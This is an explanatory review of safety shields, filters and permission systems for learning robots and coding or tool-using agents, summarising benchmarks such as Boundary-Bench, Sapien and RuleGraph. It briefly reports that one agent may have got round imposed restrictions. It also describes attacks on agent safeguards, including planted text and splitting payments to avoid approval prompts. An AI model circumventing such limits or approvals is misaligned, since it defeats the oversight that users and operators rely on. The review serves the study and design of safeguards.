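Let Ω* be the largest set of states in which the robot can always stay safe, which corresponds to a shield's winning region. An action is safe if all its possible outcomes lie in Ω*. A filter φ turns a proposed action *a* in state *s* into an executed action φ(*s*, *a*). It is perfect if two conditions hold in every state of Ω*:

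- φ(*s*, *a*) is safe, whatever the planner proposes.
- φ(*s*, *a*) = *a* whenever *a* is already safe.

The theorem treats the filter as part of the environment and has three parts. First, the robot never leaves Ω* during training. Second, a learning algorithm guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments of this type also converges in the filtered one. Third, the best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the rule.

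The third part follows from comparing two equations. In the filtered environment, the value of a state, meaning the most reward the planner can expect from there on, is

V(*s*) = max over all *a* of [ *r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + γ E V(*s*′) ]

where *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The filter turns every proposal into a safe action, and the planner can get any safe action it wants by proposing it. So the maximum over all proposals equals the maximum over safe actions alone. That gives exactly the equation for the best safe policy, and since the equation has only one solution, the two values are the same. In the kitchen example, the three proposals earn 0, 8 and 0 with the filter on, and the best of these is the detour.

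The theorem depends on these assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| Ω* is not empty, and the states, actions and rewards meet some technical conditions | If Ω* is empty, no behaviour is safe for good |
| Every training episode starts inside Ω* | No policy can guarantee safety from outside, for example if someone puts the bottle against a moving gripper |
| The environment and the rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded | The planner may learn the best policy for conditions that no longer hold |
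| The algorithm explores enough and adjusts its estimates at a suitable rate | The planner may settle on a worse policy |
| The filter is perfect and never changes | The consequences depend on the fault |

Oh and colleagues say little about what happens with a faulty filter, but much of it follows from the proof.

An overcautious filter breaks the second condition. The planner then learns the best policy among the actions the filter allows, and training cannot recover the blocked ones. If the filter also blocked the detour, the arm's best option would be to wait, which earns no reward. This fits Yang and Yoshida's finding that trained robots did little better than random ones under a conservative shield. The theorem does not cover AutoSafe either, because blending can alter actions that were already safe.

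An imperfect filter lets some hazards through, and training may make the problem worse. Training reinforces actions that earn reward, so if the filter misses a dangerous shortcut past the bottle, the planner will tend to learn to use it often. The hazard rate after training could then be higher than a test with random actions would suggest, unless a lower reward or an early end to the episode discourages the shortcut.

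Changing the filter after training puts the planner in a different environment from the one it learned in. A stricter filter may block a detour the planner relies on, while a looser one may permit a better route that the planner won't learn to use without further training.

#### Two learned filters in practice

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks. In one, the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or a wall. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. They used two filters:

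- The *value-based* filter used a neural network to estimate whether an action was safe.
- The *rollout-based* filter simulated up to 100 steps of a fallback manoeuvre after each proposed action, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a safe stop.

Over five training runs per task, the rollout-based filter prevented every violation. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either of the two methods without a filter. Both filters matched or exceeded the unfiltered methods' final rewards. On the circle task, the rollout-based filter led to the highest reward, and training converged faster. The team attributes this to the filter preventing the many crashes that result from driving fast near a wall, so the learner wasted fewer attempts.

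The reward was probably higher because the unfiltered methods had not found the best safe policy, not because a filter can beat that policy. The record of no violations also leaves out the training of the filters themselves. Training their fallback controller took 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for each driving task, and presumably included many simulated crashes. The same filter can serve several tasks, so this training need not be repeated for each one.

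#### Opponents that also learn

A robot that plays against another learner does not have a fixed environment, so the theorem does not apply directly. Wu and colleagues prove a version for two players with perfect filters. If neither player can gain by changing its strategy in the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to any other safe strategy in the original game. This result does not protect a player from an opponent willing to break the rules.

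S2C still did well against such opponents in the symmetric game, even though its learned filter was imperfect and 10% of its games contained a violation. The strongest opponent won 11 percentage points more games than it lost against S2C, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other methods. However, none of these opponents had trained specifically to beat S2C, and one that had might find weaknesses that these did not.

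### Dependence on the overlay

The theorem also requires the same filter after training, because the best policy in the filtered environment may be hazardous without it. Suppose the overlay replaced the direct path with the detour instead of with waiting. Proposing either path would then earn 8 points, so the learner would have no reason to prefer the detour. This would not matter with the overlay on, but if someone removed it, the arm might drive straight into the bottle.

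In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off its opponent. Before the learner's snake reached a crossing, a shield estimated the risk of a collision in each corridor and blocked the dangerous ones.

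With a simple learning agent, the shield prevented every loss by collision during training. The trained agent won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for an agent trained without a shield. The shield was still on when the first agent played these games, so the comparison does not separate what that agent had learned from the shield's help.

The team then trained agents with neural networks and examined how safe the final policies were. One agent concentrated on eating apples. It earned 30 points per apple and 100 for winning that way, and lost 100 points for a defeat or tie. The other agent's rewards encouraged it to take risks and cut off its opponent. The team trained each agent with no shield, an ordinary shield, or an *informed* shield, which also subtracted points for every blocked action (100 for the apple-eating agent).

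An ordinary shield gives the learner no feedback about blocked corridors. The network's estimate for such a corridor therefore comes from other situations and may be too high. If the network rates a blocked corridor at 40 points and the safe one at 35, the snake will take the blocked one as soon as the shield is gone. The informed shield was supposed to correct these estimates.

In most experiments, policies trained with either kind of shield behaved less safely than those trained without one. Missing feedback therefore cannot fully explain why shielded training produces less safe policies. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with a shield still needs it after training.

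Another likely cause is that the informed shield blocked dangerous moves as well as penalising them, so the snake never practised escaping from a bad position. When it played without the shield, a single mistake could put it in a situation it had never seen. An agent trained without the shield had lost many games from such positions and could learn from them.

Penalties worked better in the drone study. When PPO chose from a list of actions and the overlay replaced unsafe choices with random ones, the penalised planner triggered the overlay in almost none of its steps. Removing the overlay would therefore probably have changed little under the same conditions. The difference may arise because hovering offers fewer opportunities for hazardous actions than a game against a moving opponent.

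An engineer can partly detect this dependence from the intervention rate. A planner that needs correcting in 82% of its steps clearly cannot work without its overlay. A low rate is less conclusive, because a snake that needs the shield at only one crossing per game may still lose every game without it.

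## When the rules forbid the task itself

Training with the overlay on can teach a planner to take a permitted route, but only if one exists. Training can't make the kitchen arm stay at least 12 centimetres from the wine bottle and still pick up a mug 8 centimetres from it. The owner has to move the bottle, change the rule or accept that the arm won't pick up the mug.

One compliant solution proves that a task is possible under the rules, but proving it impossible requires showing that every way of finishing it breaks a rule. Failed attempts do not show this, because a better planner might succeed. In a small model, a computer can check every sequence of actions, much as it does when it builds a shield. For an open-ended job, a person usually has to read the task and look for a requirement that conflicts with a rule.

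### Coding tasks at three levels of restriction

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, looked for both kinds of evidence. Their test, Boundary-Bench, gives coding agents 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of jobs that an agent does by typing commands. Each of twelve agents (a language model plus the software that runs it) attempted every task three times at each of three levels:

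- **Open:** the agent has administrator rights, unrestricted internet access and permission to write anywhere.
- **Ordinary user:** the agent loses its administrator rights but keeps the rest.
- **Strict:** the agent can also reach only a fixed list of internet domains, and can write only to its workspace and a few other folders.

The operating system enforces the limits. Nobody tells the agent about them, so it sees only an ordinary error, such as a refused connection.

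The team first ran each task's official solution under the strict rules, and 50 still worked. For another 32 tasks, the researchers wrote a compliant solution, often one that installs a tool in the workspace instead of a system folder. The remaining seven had no known compliant solution. Six require the agent to write to a protected location, for example by installing a program in a system folder that the task names. The seventh needs a file available only from a blocked website.

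The evidence that these seven tasks are impossible is weaker than the evidence that the other 82 are possible. Davidovich and colleagues call the seven guaranteed failures, but the success rates they report imply 18 passes in 252 strict runs. They found 13 passes on the task with the blocked file, where agents submitted the right number without downloading anything, perhaps from memory. That doesn't explain all 18. Grok 4.5 passed five times on the seven tasks but attempted each only three times, so at least two of its passes were on the other six. Either the checks on those tasks are also faulty, or the agent got round the rules or found a solution the team had missed.

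#### Where the successes went

Under the strict rules, every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and cost rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. The table shows four of the twelve agents, with the cost of attempting all 89 tasks once:

| Agent | Open | Ordinary user | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% / $46 | 73.0% / $82 | 74.9% / $123 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% / $46 | 72.3% / $50 | 74.2% / $59 |
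| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% / $13 | 56.6% / $14 | 53.9% / $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% / $114 | 60.3% / $136 | 55.1% / $138 |

Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest increase in cost, while Luna had almost the reverse. On the 82 tasks with a compliant solution, the drops in success were smaller, from 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 for Sonnet 5.

The published rates imply 2,360 successes in 3,204 open runs and 1,903 in the same number of strict runs, a net loss of 457. They also show roughly where those successes went:

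| Source of the loss | Successes lost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with no known compliant solution | 203 | 44% |
| Valid solutions that the original checks rejected | 36 | 8% |
| Other failures on tasks with a compliant solution | 218 | 48% |

A little under half of the apparent loss in task success came from rules that made the task impossible, so better agents could not legitimately have recovered it. A better planner might have avoided the losses in the last row. On the 82 solvable tasks, the agents rarely gave up early. The share of runs that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that ended with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. Longer time limits might therefore recover some of these losses without any change to the planner or the rules.

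Extra work explains much of the cost. The team ran Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strict rules and read all 200 records. When a rule blocked the usual method, the agent typically built its tools from source code or found substitute data. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, while success held at 84% on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

A company could predict much of this before running any agent by checking which tasks' known solutions fail under the proposed rules. Success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks whose official solution still worked, but from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 that needed a new one.

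#### Why one strict test is not enough

The twelve agents' average success rate was 73.7% at the open level, 61.4% for an ordinary user and 59.4% under the strict rules. Removing administrator rights therefore accounts for about six sevenths of the loss. A test that compared only the open and strict levels could have led a company to blame the internet restrictions and relax them for little benefit.

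Results at the middle level also show that cost and success can change at different points. Grok 4.5 succeeded about as often at both restricted levels, but its cost rose by another half between them.

Still, testing three levels in one fixed order cannot isolate each rule's effect. The last step changes internet access, file access and the remaining privileges together. If the internet restrictions had come first, they might have accounted for more of the loss.

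#### Valid solutions marked as failures

Some of the benchmark's checks required the agent to have administrator rights. One task is to build a working copy of SQLite, a database program, that the agent can call by name. Under the strict rules, agents built it correctly in their workspace, but the check covered only the places where an administrator would install it, so all 36 runs failed. With a corrected check, 80.6% passed, compared with 97.2% at the open level.

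The team corrected five checks in this way. Each correction could only add an acceptable location or method, and the same check applied at every level, so the strict runs were not graded more leniently. Scores rose on two of the five tasks. On a statistics task, nearly all the agents calculated the right answers but still failed because they installed the software where only their own script could find it.

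#### The cost of rules without their benefit

Boundary-Bench measures how much the restrictions reduce task success, but not how much harm they prevent. Its tasks are ordinary jobs, and the study doesn't count data leaks or destroyed files. A loss of 18 points might be worth accepting on a server that holds medical records but not on an empty test machine, though these results aren't enough to judge either case.

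*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measures both harm and ability. It pairs each of 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless twin that involves similar work, and scores an agent's safety only on tasks whose twin the agent completed. Claude Opus 4.8, run in Claude Code, completed 92.0% of the twins and caused verified harm on 20.9% of the risky tasks on which it was scored. Completing a twin shows that the agent can do similar work, but not that the risky task can be done within the rules. The benchmark's checks therefore also distinguish unfinished work from a decision to stop because there was no authorised way to finish.

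### Detailed rules and all-or-nothing permissions

Some conflicts between rule and task arise only because the rule is crude. Suppose someone asks an agent to pay an invoice from a company, Acme. Banning the payment tool prevents the job, but allowing it lets the agent pay anyone any amount. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, present a system that can require the agent to read the invoices first, and then pay only Acme and only the amount on its invoice.

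A language model writes these rules for each task from the user's request and the tool descriptions. It normally does so before the agent has read any emails or web pages, so text planted there cannot influence the rules. If the request depends on something the agent has not yet read, such as a to-do list, Sapien leaves that part of the rules blank and fills it in once the agent has fetched the list.

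The team used four models and two benchmarks to compare Sapien with an agent without rules and an agent limited to a list of permitted tools, also written for each task. On the 97 short tasks of AgentDojo, Sapien completed one to five fewer than the agent without rules, depending on the model, and the agent with the tool list completed up to two fewer. Sapien did better than the agent with the tool list with two of the four models.

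The advantage of detailed rules was more consistent on Toolathlon, whose tasks can take dozens of steps. On a sample of 20 tasks, Sapien succeeded in 43 of 80 runs and the agent without rules in 45, a difference that could easily be chance. The tool list did worse than Sapien with three models and matched it with the fourth. The team ran the full set of 108 tasks with only one model, and Sapien's success rate was within 4% of the rate without rules.

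One AgentDojo task shows why a tool list can reduce task success more than Sapien does. The user asked the agent to complete a to-do list from an email. The tool list left out the email-sending tool because the user hadn't asked for any messages and the tool could leak data. One item on the to-do list required a reply, so the agent could not finish. Sapien waited until the agent had read the to-do list, then allowed an email to that sender only.

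Detailed rules also gave more protection. The team assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and tested whether the rules would let it reach the attacker's goal. Sapien blocked 64.6% of 212 attacks on Toolathlon, while the tool list blocked 32.4%. Tasks took longer with Sapien, averaging 679 seconds compared with 548 without rules.

#### When the detailed rules were too tight

The model that writes the rules has no access to the data the agent will encounter, so its rules are sometimes wrong. One rule required the hotel name from the user's request, "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury". Another rejected a change to a rent "standing order" because the bank stored it as a single payment. Some rules left out a tool the agent needed to read information. Each of these errors made a harmless task difficult or impossible.

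The agent's chance of recovering depended on which step the rules blocked. On Toolathlon, it got past 84% of blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, the agent followed only 17 of 54 blocks with an allowed action, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a block failed. The AgentDojo blocks mostly affected the one change the user had asked for, such as a new payment amount, so the agent had no alternative to try.

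### Stopping, doing part of the job or asking

When a rule and a task really conflict, the simplest response is to stop, which is also the right one if the whole instruction is harmful. *LEASH* (2026) includes robot tests with a series of instructions, some harmful and some safe. A test counts as a safe success only if the robot stops the harmful tasks in time and completes the safe ones. A robot that discovers the conflict halfway through cooking may leave a pan on a lit burner, so it is better to check for a compliant plan before the first step, if the robot knows enough by then.

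#### Leaving out the forbidden part

Stopping wastes the permitted part of a mixed instruction. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, give the example of a robot asked to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. Their system, RuleGraph, drops the request about the oven and moves the mitt. It works as follows:

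1. It splits the instruction into parts and judges each one in the context of the whole.
2. If harmless parts are dangerous in combination, it removes the smallest set that breaks the combination. If it can't identify that set, it rejects all of those parts.
3. It forms a goal from the remaining parts and checks that the goal is safe. If no safe goal is left, it refuses.
4. It makes a separate plan for each relevant rule, then merges the plans in stages until one plan satisfies every rule.

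The team tested it on 97 simulated household instructions, most of which combined legitimate tasks with a harmful one. To count as correct, a system had to do all of the legitimate tasks and nothing harmful, or refuse if everything was harmful. SafePlan, one of the systems compared, screens the instruction before planning.

| Safeguard | Harmful outcome | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
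| One plan, judged as a whole | 14.4% | 18.6% |
| RoboGuard | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 83.5% |

The gap in the last column partly reflects the scoring, which gives no credit to a system that prevents the harm by refusing a mixed instruction, and the older systems were built to accept or reject whole plans. RuleGraph's record of zero harmful outcomes in 97 cases is more informative, although it is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and the team wrote the mixed instructions itself. The record doesn't come from refusing everything, because RuleGraph completed all 40 purely safe instructions in a separate test.

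Splitting up the rules improved task success. When a single planner handled all the rules at once, correct handling fell from 83.5% to 67.0%. Harmful outcomes rose to 2.1%, or two cases, which is too few to show a real difference in safety.

Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that RoboGuard approved to an error in a formula written by its language model. For the oven, the model wrote a rule against switching it *off*, so RoboGuard approved the plan to leave it running. In another case, an instruction to put a carbon monoxide detector in a closet would have disabled it by unplugging it. The formulas banned switching the detector off but not unplugging it, and they required it to end up on the closet shelf. This made the attacker's goal a safety rule, which no later part of the system checked. RuleGraph's language models can make similar mistakes, but a later check can still catch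 a hazard that one stage misses.

Doing part of a job can also leave the user worse off. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel one flight and book another, and the rules forbid the new booking. Cancelling is legitimate on its own, but it would leave the traveller without a flight. RuleGraph checks whether each part has a legitimate purpose and whether the remaining goal is safe, but not whether the user would still want that part without the rest. An agent should therefore check this before it does anything it cannot undo.

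#### Calling a person

*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the robot asks for human help after three plans fail inspection. A small network selects relevant rules from a library, and a language model plans with them. Another model inspects the plan and either approves it or returns a corrected set of rules for a new attempt.

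Calling a person after three failures prevents endless retries, but three failures do not show that the task is impossible under the rules. A weak planner or a mistaken inspector can also cause them. The person needs to know the cause in order to respond correctly, by giving the planner a hint if it missed a permitted route, or by making a decision about the rule or the task if the two really conflict.

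The inspectors were good at recognising bad plans but worse at correcting them. On 390 test cases, three versions of the inspector made the right pass-or-fail decision 90.0% to 97.7% of the time. When they correctly failed a plan, their full correction matched the expected one in only 35.3% to 67.1% of cases. In a separate test on five groups of ten scenes, 20% to 50% of the final plans passed both the inspector and a human reviewer's check for safety and completeness.

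The study doesn't report how often the robot called for help, or whether help led to a safe success. Some of the unsuccessful plans may have led the robot to call for help. Others may have passed the inspector and failed only the human review, in which case the robot would have gone ahead without calling for help.

A robot can also ask before it fails. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of whether robots know when to decline, includes a prompt that tells the robot to abstain if a task has contradictory requirements or would create an avoidable risk. If the user's answer could make the task possible, the robot should ask for clarification instead. This separates simple questions, such as which mug the owner means, from requests to break a rule.

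### Relaxing a rule during a task

A person who is called in may want to waive the rule. The best argument for allowing this is that rules are often wrong in particular cases. If a rule blocks a hotel booking because the database shortens the hotel's name, an exception lets the task succeed without making it less safe. Some coding tools already allow such exceptions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts in Gemini CLI and Codex that ask the user to extend the agent's permissions in one specific way.

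Agents can ask for approval without constantly interrupting people. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), agents with an approval system completed all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, averaging 0.75 prompts per task. But the approvers were simulated, and real people are less reliable.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people without a software background. Each supervised a simulated day in which an agent tried to take 18 actions, seven of them outside the user's request. One group could first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. The agent carried out 148 of the group's 245 out-of-scope actions, including 133 that users approved when asked.

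Not all of those approvals were mistakes, since a user may welcome an action they didn't request, and no real money was at stake. A second group, which had no rules and approved or refused each action individually, blocked about 20 percentage points more of the out-of-scope actions, so asking people can't alone explain the problem. Still, a rule that sends the decision back to the user gives much less protection than one that settles it in advance.

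People may also approve requests without considering them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make the effect clear, for example by showing a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, not growing trust.

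Another objection is that the person asking for the exception may not be the one who bears the risk. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes a passenger who tells a robot taxi to drive off-road. The trip would be safe for the passenger but damage the car, so the taxi refuses. The passenger cannot reasonably waive that rule, though the car's owner might. Likewise, a dinner guest shouldn't be able to waive the rule that protects the host's wine, and nobody in the kitchen should be able to waive one that protects a child.

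Attackers can also combine exceptions to get around a rule. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attacker who split a large payment into small ones always avoided the approval prompt unless the rules also limited the total.

These objections apply more to open-ended exceptions than to exceptions in general. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a compromise in which some actions are always forbidden, low-risk ones go ahead automatically, and a person decides on the rest. The system sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. Before the task starts, when nobody is in a hurry to finish it, whoever writes the rules therefore decides which ones allow exceptions.

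For the kitchen arm, the owner might allow exceptions to the 12-centimetre margin but not to the rule against touching the bottle. If the mug is eight centimetres from the bottle, the arm could show the owner its planned path, ask to come within five centimetres for that one grasp, and return to the full margin afterwards. If the owner doesn't answer, the arm should leave the mug where it is. The planner should never be able to grant the exception itself, for the same reason that a shield shouldn't weaken just because the robot has stopped making progress.
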